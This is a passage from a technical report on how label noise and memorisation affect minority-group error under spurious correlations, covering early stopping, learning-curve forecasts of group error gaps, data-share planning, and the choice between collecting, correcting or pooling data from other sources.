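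Preventing memorisation does not fix minority-group error when the core features are poor. With ε well above 1−γ, a model too small to memorise still follows the background under ordinary training, because the background is the best predictor of the training labels. The small models on CelebA and Waterbirds needed reweighting as well as limited capacity.

Deep networks have no equally simple limit. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with 669,706 weights on 60,000 handwritten digits. After 200 epochs (passes through the data), the network had fitted 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. For large image networks, a few thousand more photographs are unlikely to end memorisation. The length of training and the strength of regularisation matter more.

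### Stopping before the wrong labels are learned

Networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions, which is the reason for stopping training early. Baygorrea and Gomes replaced 20% of the labels in a digit training set with wrong ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 97.3% after about 6 epochs and ended at 85.5%. The network had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 11 and half by epoch 18.

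A small validation set was enough to find a good stopping point, even with noisy labels. For noise rates up to 60%, the epoch with the best accuracy on 500 noisily labelled validation images was at most half a percentage point less accurate than the best epoch. At 80% noise, the gap was 3.8 points.

Early stopping doesn't always help, though. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 pictures of each, plus 1,400 pictures of cars labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every car, and hardly got worse afterwards. The same happened when the randomly labeled images were cats and dogs.

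Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's theory covers a simpler model than a deep network: a fixed kernel, which predicts from similarities between inputs. One part of the kernel learns the shared rule, and the other adjusts the prediction for individual training examples. If the second part is too weak, fitting wrong labels distorts the shared rule, so stopping training early helps. If it is too strong, test error falls throughout training but doesn't get as low as it could. At the boundary between these cases, fitting every label gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. They leave open how deep networks come to behave like the boundary case.

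Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 113 and found that the networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. This happened with full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, and also on handwritten digits. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images and saw the usual order, so batch size may be part of the explanation. With full-batch training, even an early checkpoint may already have memorised wrong labels.

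All three studies measured accuracy over the whole test set, and early stopping may affect a minority group differently. In the running example at η = 0.1, the predictions of a network that has learned only the background disagree with the labels of both the 9 correctly labeled minority examples and the 99 mislabeled majority examples. Stopping training early enough to avoid fitting the mislabeled examples may therefore also prevent the network from learning from the 9 minority examples.

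Overall accuracy on a noisy validation set barely distinguishes these outcomes. On recorded labels, the core and background classifiers have error rates of 10% and 10.8%, a difference of four images in 500. The stopping time should instead depend on minority error, measured on labels an expert has checked.

### Checking whether memorisation is the cause

The most direct check is the share of training examples known to be mislabeled for which the model predicts the wrong recorded label, which Baygorrea and Gomes call the memorised fraction. They warn that it can be above zero without any memorisation. When they changed 40% of the labels, each to the next digit, the fraction was 21% after one epoch, and about 19 percentage points of that were due to chance.

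Spurious correlations make a model more likely to match wrong labels it has not memorised. A classifier that uses only the background classifies every duck in a forest as a landbird, so it matches the recorded label whenever such a duck is mislabeled "landbird". A test for memorisation should therefore use mislabeled majority examples, where both the bird and the background contradict the recorded label. If the model reproduces 45 of 50 such labels but misclassifies only 2% of new majority examples, it has memorised the wrong labels.

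If an audit has not found enough wrong labels, a team can deliberately flip some majority labels in a separate diagnostic run. Flipping 100 labels adds only one percentage point of noise to a set of 10,000, but in a set of 1,000 it would add ten points and change the behaviour under study.

Next, compare training and test error within each true group, using only examples with confirmed labels.

| Minority training error | Minority test error | Likely explanation |
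|---|---|---|
| Near zero | High | The model has memorised the minority examples |
| High | High | The model follows the background and has not memorised the exceptions |
| Near zero | Low | The model has learned features that carry over to new minority examples |

The large models on CelebA match the first row. In the running example, only about nine minority examples have correct labels at η = 0.1, so one or two errors change the training figure a lot. Overall training accuracy is a useful cross-check. At η = 0.1, a model that has memorised nothing should score about 90% on the recorded labels, so a score of 99% means it has fitted most of the wrong ones.

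A measure based on gradients may help find the memorised examples. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) recorded the gradient each training example produces in a network's last layer and calculated how many independent directions those gradients span. The number rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell afterwards. In some experiments the rise began before test accuracy dropped, although they identified its start only in retrospect. At the peak, 69% to 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the number had artificially corrupted labels. On photographs with natural annotation errors, the figure was 94%. If the data contain a spurious correlation, correctly labelled minority examples might also rank high, so an expert should look at the images before anyone deletes them.

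The last step is to repeat the training run with stronger regularisation, using a penalty large enough to leave some labels unfitted. Baygorrea and Gomes found that a weight decay of 0.0001 hardly reduced the damage from memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on CelebA from 0.0001 to 0.1, and their large networks no longer fitted every label. Liu and Lu showed on their arithmetic task that stronger regularisation also raises the model size needed for complete memorisation.

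The repeat should include a reweighted run if the groups are known. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the stronger penalty substantially lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but did not improve models trained the ordinary way. If accuracy on known wrong labels and minority error both fall, memorisation was probably part of the problem. If only accuracy on the wrong labels falls, the background may still be the better predictor on the training mix, and more data with the same mix would probably not help either, even if it ended memorisation. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a penalty on large weights can itself favour the background when the bird's features need larger weights.

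## Forecasting the gap from smaller training sets

A team that already has some data can train on subsets of different sizes, plot each group's error against size, and extend the curves to the size it is considering. Each group needs its own curve because overall error follows the majority almost exactly when the minority is 1% of the data. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) warns that trends in overall performance can hide poor results for subpopulations. A conventional power calculation, the usual way to choose a sample size in statistics, is a poor substitute because it ignores the learning method. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites a case where such a calculation failed to predict how much data a classifier needed.

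### A curve for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's loss as the sum of three parts:

loss_g ≈ a_g n_g^(−p) + b_g n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the total. The first term covers what a classifier can learn only from group g, such as how a duck looks against trees. The second covers what it can learn from any example, such as the shape of a duck's bill. The floor δ_g is the loss that remains with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues' learning curves had no separate term for data from other groups.

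The exponents p and q determine how quickly each term shrinks as the training set grows. Quadrupling the data halves a term if its exponent is 0.5, but reduces it by only 13% if the exponent is 0.1.

If a team trains a separate classifier for each group, other groups' data cannot help, so b_g is zero. If the groups are irrelevant to the task, a_g is zero. Rolf and colleagues also worked out a case in between, a linear regression in which two groups share the weights on d features but each has its own constant. The expected squared error in group g is then

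σ²(1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

where σ² is the variance of the random variation in the outcome. Only the group's own examples reveal its constant, while every example helps to estimate the shared weights.

Rolf and colleagues write σ_g² and τ_g² for this report's a_g and b_g, α_g for a group's share of the training set, and γ_g for its share of the population the classifier will be used on. The minority's α_g is 1−γ in this report's notation. Members of their groups share only an attribute, such as the patient's age, while members of the groups here also share a label.

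The formula applies only above a minimum group size, which Rolf and colleagues set between 50 and 2,500 examples depending on the dataset. The running example has only 10 minority examples, which is below this whole range. At γ = 0.99, a team needs 5,000 examples to get 50 from the minority, the bottom of the range. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) also reports that power laws break down with about five examples per class.

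### A gap that widens before it narrows

If the group shares stay fixed, n_min = (1−γ)n and n_maj = γn. Subtracting the majority's curve from the minority's gives

gap(n) = A n^(−p) + B n^(−q) + (δ_min − δ_maj)

with A = a_min(1−γ)^(−p) − a_maj γ^(−p) and B = b_min − b_maj. Scarcity usually makes A positive. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, it multiplies a_min by 10 and a_maj by only 1.005.

If A and B are both positive, the gap shrinks steadily towards the difference between the floors. If both are negative, it widens towards that difference. If they have opposite signs, the gap can change direction once. For example, it widens and then narrows when A is positive, B is negative, q is larger than p, and the B term is large enough at small training sizes.

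The following numbers are invented to show this. Let γ = 0.99, p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, and let the two error rates be

minority error = 0.5 n_min^(−0.2) + 0.05

majority error = 6 n^(−0.5) + 0.02

| n | Minority examples | Majority error | Minority error | Gap (points) | Minority error ÷ majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.0% | 36.5% | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 11.5% | 28.9% | 17.4 | 2.5 |
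| 16,000 | 160 | 6.7% | 23.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| 64,000 | 640 | 4.4% | 18.7% | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| 256,000 | 2,560 | 3.2% | 15.4% | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 | 2.5 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded errors.) Both groups improve in every row, but the gap widens until n reaches about 3,900. It returns to its starting value at about 29,000 and falls to 10 points only at about 1.3 million. A team whose largest subset had 4,000 examples would see the gap only widen and might wrongly conclude that more data always widens it.

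*Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that many learning curves are nearly straight when plotted against 1/√n. The majority curve fits this rule, so four times the data removes half of the error that more data could remove. The minority curve is flatter, and four times the data removes only 24% of its removable error.

When all subsets have the same group shares, n_g and n rise together, so a fit can't separate the first term from the second. A team that plans to add only data with the same mix can still fit one power term and a floor for each group. But forecasting the effect of adding minority examples alone requires subsets with different shares. In the invented example, the minority curve has no second term, so 30 more minority examples would lower the minority error as much as 3,000 more examples with the original mix.

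### Fits on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to 124 combinations of group sizes per dataset, with ten training runs for each. They allowed the exponents to differ between groups. The loss is the error rate for CIFAR-4 and Adult, and the average distance between the predicted and true star ratings for Goodreads. For ISIC and Mooc it is one minus the AUROC, where the AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

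| Dataset and task | Group | Own-group term | Total-size term | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: moves by air or land | Animals | 1.9 n_g^(−0.47) | about 0 | 0.001 |
| | Vehicles | 1.6 n_g^(−0.54) | about 0 | 0.001 |
| ISIC: skin lesion malignant or benign | Aged 55 and over | 0.61 n_g^(−0.20) | about 0 | about 0 |
| | Under 55 | 0.26 n_g^(−0.13) | 0.61 n^(−0.30) | about 0 |
| Goodreads: rating from a book review | History | 0.16 n_g^(−0.074) | 2.5 n^(−0.37) | 0.41 |
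| | Fantasy | 0.62 n_g^(−0.020) | 3.1 n^(−0.39) | about 0 |
| Mooc: student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less | 0.08 n_g^(−0.14) | 0.73 n^(−0.63) | about 0 |
| | More than secondary | 0.038 n_g^(−0.068) | 0.54 n^(−0.61) | about 0 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Women | 0.078 n_g^(−0.018) | 0.43 n^(−0.59) | about 0 |
| | Men | 0.066 n_g^(−0.21) | 0.47 n^(−0.50) | 0.16 |

The paper labels the published values σ_g and τ_g, which would mean squaring them to get the multipliers. But squaring them would put the error for women in Adult at about 0.6%, while a nearly identical fit that included sex as a feature has a floor of 5.5%. The table therefore uses the published values as the multipliers.

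On CIFAR-4, a group's error depends almost entirely on the number of examples from that group, so adding photographs of vehicles would barely reduce the error on animals. On Goodreads, Mooc and Adult, the total size of the training set matters too, and the part of the error that depends on total size falls faster than the part that depends on the group's own examples.

The floors are much less reliable than the overall shape. On Goodreads, the history and fantasy curves are nearly the same over the range of the data, even though history has a floor of 0.41 and fantasy a floor of zero, which seems to imply a large gap with unlimited data. At 25,000 reviews per genre, history's floor and own-group term add up to 0.49, while the fantasy term is 0.51. The fantasy term has an exponent of 0.020, so halving it would take 2⁵⁰ times as many reviews. The curves differ only in how the fitting procedure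 divided a nearly flat line between a floor and a very slow decline. The standard deviation for the fantasy floor is 0.72, more than the whole predicted loss. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading much into individual parameters.

Another weakness, which matters more for spurious correlations, is that the formula requires b_g to be zero or positive, so under the formula extra data from other groups can never do harm. In ISIC, it did. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a study called SONIC, in which every lesion was benign and many images contained coloured dots. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Rolf and colleagues suggest that different proportions of malignant lesions may be part of the reason. The dots may also have acted as a spurious feature, as water does for waterbirds.

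### Planning group shares from a pilot

The same formula can suggest how to divide a fixed number of examples between groups. Let π_g be group g's share of the population where the classifier will be used. If all groups have the same exponents, the training shares that minimise average loss are

share of g = (π_g a_g)^(1/(1+p)) / [the sum of (π_h a_h)^(1/(1+p)) over all groups h]

At these shares, one more example lowers the average loss by the same amount whichever group it comes from. The total-size terms and the floors don't affect the best shares because moving examples between groups doesn't change them. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, with equal multipliers and p = 0.5, the best share is 4.5%, or 45 examples in 1,000 instead of 10. With p = 0.2, it is 2.1%. So even a team that cares only about average loss should over-represent a small group, unless that group has an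 unusually small multiplier. Lowering the worst group's loss may require a different share.

In the experiments, average loss changed little over a wide middle range of group shares, while the losses of individual groups changed considerably. Average loss rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of CIFAR-4. A team can therefore often reduce one group's loss without raising the average much.

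Rolf and colleagues tested this kind of planning on Goodreads. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, trained on subsets of it, and fitted a curve for each genre. They then chose the genre shares that minimised the larger of the two forecast losses, drew a new training set with those shares, and measured the result. The new sets had 5,000 to 40,000 reviews, up to eight times the size of the pilot. Over ten repetitions, each with a new pilot, these shares gave a lower average worst-genre loss at every size than equal shares or population shares, without raising the average loss.

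The recommended shares were nevertheless very unstable.

| Size of new training set | Recommended share of history reviews, across ten pilots | Best single share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

For a set of 40,000, the recommended number of history reviews was one in one pilot and nearly 33,000 in another. Many of the recommended shares were also outside the range tested in the pilot, where the most unequal subsets had about 6% of reviews from the rarer genre. Even these results came under favourable conditions, with known groups and a test set of 25,000 reviews, far more than most teams with 5,000 training examples would have. The experiment supports using a pilot to decide which group needs more data, but gives little support for using one to set a precise share for a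 training set eight times as large.

### Groups that don't respond to their share

For some groups, their share of the training data hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) held training set size fixed and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. For each subgroup, they trained a model on a random sample, then continued training on each mix, with nine runs per mix.

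When the whole network was retrained, the fitted rise in a subgroup's accuracy from 0% to 100% was 12.9 points for the source of a skin photograph, 3.4 points for the angle of an X-ray, and 0.4 points for the sex of the X-ray patients. Three common explanations did not consistently predict these differences: how rare a subgroup was, how poorly the first model did on it, and how unbalanced its labels were.

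Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer lies in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each input just before the final layer. If two subgroups with the same label have similar representations, training on one should serve the other. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two final layers trained on different mixes over the same fixed representation, they proved that

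change in subgroup accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

A small distance therefore guarantees that the share has little effect on a subgroup beyond any change in overall accuracy. Larger distances went with greater sensitivity in practice, though they don't guarantee it. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 for networks fully retrained or trained from scratch, and from 0.60 to 0.95 for two large pretrained X-ray models. In a model trained to reduce the distance, sensitivity fell from 1 point to zero. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because the initial effect was small and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%.

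For Waterbirds, the equivalent test would compare the representations of waterbirds on land with those of waterbirds on water. It takes little compute because it needs only one trained model, but distances estimated from small groups tend to be too high. Alloula and colleagues did not study rare groups created by a strong spurious correlation. They also swapped examples without adding any, so a subgroup whose performance is insensitive to its share of the training data might still improve if the whole training set grew.

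They also repeated Rolf and colleagues' curve-fitting procedure on the X-rays, with poor results. For one sex, the estimated size parameter τ_g was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. When a group's loss barely changes with its share, many different curves fit equally well.

### How often trends continue

Research on language models provides a broader test of extrapolation, because developers routinely use small models to predict the performance of large ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. In 18 of them (39%), performance was close to linear in a simple transformation of the model's loss on general text. In the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

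Some trends also depended on the experimental setup. Performance on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another. One study showed no trend on a set of yes/no questions because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A pilot whose subsets are too close in size could miss a trend in the same way.

The 39% figure describes how well general loss predicts performance on a particular task, not how often learning curves like those Rolf and colleagues fitted succeed. The equivalent mistake here would be to predict minority error from overall loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, attribute much of the irregularity to how researchers score the models. On a multiple-choice exam, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the answer, and 61% when they scored the letter and the full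 text together.

Held and colleagues also measured gaps directly, as the ratio of one group's loss to another's. When they trained a small language model on more text without enlarging it, its loss fell on every regional variety of English, but the ratios to US English hardly changed. If the ratio stays constant while errors fall, the gap in percentage points still shrinks. For example, if errors of 20% and 30% fall to 10% and 15%, the gap halves. In the invented example above, the gap narrows from 17.4 to 12.2 points while the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4.8. A team should decide which measure it cares about before looking at the forecast.

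A single fitted curve also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, used 60 to 360 medical images to predict AUROC with up to 20,000, and put a 95% interval around each prediction. Their model combines a power law with a flexible random deviation and prior limits on how good the classifier could become. On six of the seven tasks with 20,000 images, the intervals were too wide, containing all or nearly all of the measured results, but on the seventh they contained only 49%. Without the prior limits, coverage on the three hardest tasks ranged from 0% to 55%. A curve based on the arctangent did about as well as the power law up to twice the pilot's size, but often failed at much larger sizes. All these forecasts were for whole test sets, and a rare group would have fewer examples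 to fit.

### Label noise and memorisation in the curve

In the simplest case, noisy training labels act like a smaller training set. If each noisy example is worth a fraction d of a clean one, the group's own term becomes

a_g (d n_g)^(−p) = d^(−p) a_g n_g^(−p)

Label noise leaves the exponent the same but increases the multiplier, so reaching a given error takes more data. At η = 0.25, d is 0.5 or 0.25, depending on which of the two discount factors derived earlier is used. The formula fails if most labels in a minority group are wrong, because the group's error may then rise with n, and a curve with positive multipliers can only fall.

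Noisy test labels also raise the measured error floor. With known groups and symmetric noise at η = 0.1, a true floor of 5% appears as 14%, and every improvement appears a fifth smaller than it is. A team could mistake the 14% for a real limit and stop collecting data that would have helped.

Memorisation is harder to correct for, because the shape of the error curve can change outside the range of the pilot. In the earlier smallest-norm calculation with η = 0.25 and 30,000 nuisance features, doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the minority error from 30% to 26%. A power law fitted to these two points predicts 20% at n = 8,000. Extending the calculation to that size gives about 25%, because the interference from memorised wrong labels grows about as fast as the minority score. Once the training set is too large for the model to memorise, that interference fades and the error can fall again,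 so a forecast based on the flat part of the curve would be too high.

*A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* describes a more flexible curve, the broken neural scaling law, which joins several power-law segments and can represent a temporary rise in error. But if a pilot's training-set sizes all fall on one side of the point where two segments meet, the pilot provides little information about the curve on the other side.

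The training schedule can also change the shape of the curve. For their image networks, Rolf and colleagues made fewer passes through the data as the training set grew, to keep the number of updates roughly constant. Each example in a large set therefore had fewer chances to be memorised, which may explain part of the apparent benefit of size.

### A forecasting protocol

Suppose a team has 20,000 training examples at γ = 0.99, about 200 of them from the minority, and is considering another 20,000 with the same mix.

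1. Set aside one test set with expert-checked labels and use it for every run. With 180 minority test images and a 20% error rate, the standard error is 3 points, so a forecast improvement of 2 points would be hard to confirm.
2. Put the training examples in random order and take nested subsets, so that each contains all the smaller ones. Sizes of 5,000, 7,900, 12,600 and 20,000 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and contain about 50, 79, 126 and 200 minority examples.
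3. Keep the group shares and the noise rate fixed. If the true groups are unknown, sample at the same rate from every combination of background and recorded label.
4. Repeat the whole sequence with at least ten random orders and starting weights. This understates the uncertainty, because every order ends with the same 20,000 examples. As a further check, split the data into two halves with no examples in common and make a forecast from each. If the two disagree widely, a forecast from the full set deserves little trust.
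5. Retune the learning rate, regularisation and training length at each size, as Harvey and colleagues did. Rolf and colleagues kept most settings fixed, which can make some sizes look worse than they need to. Also record how many known wrong labels the model reproduces. If that share changes sharply between sizes, don't fit a single curve through all of them.
6. Fit each group's curve to the three smaller sizes and predict the error at 20,000. If the prediction is poor, stop there. Otherwise, refit with all four sizes, once with a free floor and once with the floor fixed at zero. Four sizes can't settle which floor is right, so the difference between the two forecasts belongs in the uncertainty.
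7. Put an interval on the gap itself. Resample the random orders and the test images, refit both groups' curves, subtract one from the other at n = 40,000, and repeat a thousand times. If the gap is now 17 points and the interval runs from 8 to 19, the data do not rule out that the purchase would achieve nothing. Buying 5,000 examples first would add another point to the curve at a quarter of the cost.

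## Choosing which data to collect or correct

A forecast for same-mix data shows what a team's current collection process can achieve. The team could instead spend the same money on collecting only minority examples, getting data from another source, or correcting existing labels. The cheapest way to increase the effective minority sample size isn't always the best way to lower minority error.

### Prices for doubling the effective minority sample

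In the running example at η = 0.25, the minority has 7.5 correct labels and 2.5 wrong ones, so its effective sample is 5. Any one of four purchases would raise it to 10. Let c be the price of an example drawn from the same group mix and given an ordinary label, f the price of finding a minority example and giving it an ordinary label, and v the price of an expert check.

| Purchase | Amount | Price |
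|---|---|---|
| Same-mix examples | 1,000 examples | 1,000c |
| Minority examples with ordinary labels | 10 examples | 10f |
| Minority examples with expert-checked labels | 5 examples | 5(f + v) |
| Corrections to existing minority labels | 745 checks | 745v |

Correcting one minority label raises the effective sample by two, so 2.5 corrections are enough. However, the mislabeled minority examples look like majority examples in the records and are mixed in with 742.5 correctly labeled ones, so an expert needs about 300 checks per correction. There is also a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that none of the ten minority labels is wrong, in which case checking would not help.

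Expert-checked minority examples are cheaper than ordinarily labeled ones when v is below f, and cheaper than same-mix data when f + v is below 200c. Checking existing labels is cheaper than same-mix data when v is below 1.34c, but it beats expert-checked minority examples only when f is more than 148 times v. With c = 1, these invented prices make each purchase the cheapest once:

| f | v | Same-mix | Minority, ordinary labels | Minority, expert labels | Correct existing labels |
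|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 125 (cheapest) | 3,725 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 (cheapest) | 350 | 37,250 |
| 400 | 5 | 1,000 (cheapest) | 4,000 | 2,025 | 3,725 |
| 400 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,005 | 745 (cheapest) |

The hardest price to estimate is f. Recognising a duck in a forest as a minority example requires knowing its label, so buying minority examples with noisy labels makes sense only if the team can find them some other way, such as with a camera at a forest pond. Otherwise, the team has to screen same-mix images. Of every 1,000, 255 look like minority examples by their recorded labels, but only 7.5 of those are. Finding five would take about 667 images and 170 expert checks. This would cost less than collecting 1,000 same-mix images if v is below about 2c.

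Collecting from a new source can take fewer images if its minority share is higher. At the same noise rate, the 10 extra minority examples would take 1,000 images from a source with a 1% minority share, 200 at 5%, and 20 at 50%.

### Why majority labels affect minority error

All four options double the effective minority sample, but they don't lower minority error equally. The next table extends the earlier smallest-norm calculation, with R = 100 and 30,000 nuisance features. The figures are predictions from that simple model, not experimental results.

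| Training set | Effective minority sample | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 30% |
| 1,000 more same-mix examples | 10 | 26% |
| 10 more minority examples, same noise | 10 | 18% |
| 5 more minority examples, correct labels | 10 | 17% |
| All minority labels corrected | 10 | 15% |
| All labels in the apparent minority group corrected | 5 | under 0.1% |

In the last row, an expert checks the 255 examples in the apparent minority group and corrects 247.5 majority labels. The effective minority sample stays at 5, but most of the interference from memorised wrong labels disappears. This takes about a third as many checks as searching for mislabeled minority examples, and the expert finds an error in 97% of them.

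Real networks are unlikely to improve this much, because the calculation assumes perfect core features and symmetric noise. Checking about 50 labels from the apparent minority group first would show whether many of the group's labels are wrong. If not, the noise may be concentrated in the minority, and finding those errors would require the targeted search described earlier.

### Relabelling on a fixed budget

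Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared ways to spend 12,000 annotations on four language tasks. One was to label 12,000 texts once each. Another was to label 4,000 texts three times each and take the majority vote. A third was to label 10,000 texts once each, train a model, and collect two more labels for each of the 1,000 texts whose labels looked most suspicious.

Voting did worst on every task and with every model. On sentiment analysis, relabelling the texts with the largest training loss gave an average accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 61.3% for single labels and 59.8% for voting. The 0.7-point advantage over single labels is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, about 1.5 points. Relabelling random texts gave lower scores than relabelling high-loss texts on all four tasks.

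Judged by the effective minority sample, voting seems to be a poor use of labels. If annotators make independent mistakes at η = 0.25, a majority vote of three is wrong 15.6% of the time. An example labeled by vote then adds as much to the effective sample as 1.375 singly labeled examples, but uses three labels. By this measure, voting is worthwhile only if obtaining an example costs more than about 4.3 times as much as labeling it once, as might be true of a medical scan.

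Chen, Yu and Bowman reported only average performance, and ranking by loss could work differently for minority groups. A network that follows the background has a low loss on a duck in a forest recorded as a landbird, so the ranking would miss that error and, more generally, noise concentrated in the minority. The network has a high loss on the apparent minority group, where most labels are wrong at η = 0.25, so the ranking would flag the mislabeled majority examples along with the correctly labeled minority examples. In the sentiment task, only 19% to 60% of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on the method.

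### When the source becomes a cue for the label

Adding a data source can create a spurious correlation that neither source had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public datasets, each treated as a hospital. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and tested on both hospitals each time. Their groups were the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 tasks (43%), even though training had previously included no data from that hospital. When the total training size was held fixed, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of tasks.

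The likely reason is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Oedema, for example, appears in 26.0% of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.2% in another. Networks can easily identify where an X-ray came from. One identified the right hospital out of four 73% of the time from a central patch of 8 × 8 pixels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect identification of four datasets from whole images. A network trained on the combined data can use the hospital as evidence of oedema, which makes it more likely to miss oedema at the hospital where it is rare.

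The pattern of errors supports this explanation. In 37 of the 47 tasks that got worse, accuracy rose for the groups that a guess based on the hospital would get right, and fell for the others. For most diseases, results were also worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original.

Compton and colleagues tried to remove the cue by discarding healthy patients' X-rays from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two hospitals' rates matched. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 tasks, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 tasks where the second hospital had already helped, probably because it discarded useful data. Even with balanced rates and a fixed training size, adding a hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of tasks.

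The problem is most severe when each class comes from a different source. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) describes two networks trained with all malignant images from one dataset and all negative images from another. On a third dataset, the networks classified nearly every image as malignant and scored 50.5% and 52.7%. The first network scored 84.6% when both classes in its training data came from a mixture of sources.

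A team can check for this problem before combining datasets by comparing label shares across sources, then trying to predict the label from parts of the data that contain no relevant information, such as image borders. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that, in a set of brain scans, features with no anatomy separated tumour from no-tumour images with 95.9% balanced accuracy because the no-tumour images came from a different source.

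### Choosing a source

No rule reliably predicts which data source will help a minority group. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied predictions of death in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They trained a classifier to distinguish each hospital's records from those of the target hospital, and used its average score to measure how different the two were. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the overall AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Across all pairs of hospitals, though, the correlation between this score and the change in AUROC was only −0.30.

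With data added from the three similar hospitals, worst-group accuracy at the same hospital fell from 75.0% to 50.0%, although overall AUROC improved. At another hospital, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 83.3%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples caused the fall at the first hospital, which had only 3 Asian patients among 2,529 (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*).

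Tan and colleagues tested several selection rules on these hospitals by adding 1,000 records from one hospital to 1,000 from another. The best choice of added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Picking the best and worst of several noisy results exaggerates this range. Neither the similarity score nor the number or share of a group's patients at the added hospital reliably predicted the change in accuracy for that group.

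A better indicator was the difference between the predicted and actual share of positive cases in the group. Accuracy usually rose when a new source reduced this difference, partly because accuracy can never exceed one minus the difference. Using this indicator requires training a model with each candidate source and having enough labeled examples from the group to check the model.

Pooling can still be useful when the test data come from an unseen source. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained networks on two datasets of eye photographs and tested them on a third. The pooled networks had an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one dataset. Pooling scored 0.034 above the worse single source and 0.048 below the better one, so it offers some protection to a team that can't tell which source is better.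 *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports more favourable results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Training on more varied visual domains helped overall, although some added domains contributed little or slightly reduced performance.

### When a new domain exposes a spurious correlation

Data from a new domain can show that a correlation is unreliable, which more data with the same mix of groups cannot do. Suppose the background matches the type of bird in 99% of photographs at one site and 70% at another, while bill shape is equally reliable at both. A method that compares the sites can identify the background as spurious. If the background matched 99% of the time at both sites, the comparison would not reveal this, however many photographs came from each site.

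Label noise makes these differences harder to detect. At η = 0.25, agreement rates of 99% and 97% become 74.5% and 73.5% when measured against recorded labels. It would take about 39,000 noisy examples per site to detect this difference as reliably as with 1,000 clean ones. If the noise rate differs between sites, the agreement between bill shape and the recorded label will also differ, so a core feature can look spurious. Expert-checked labels from both sites would solve both problems.

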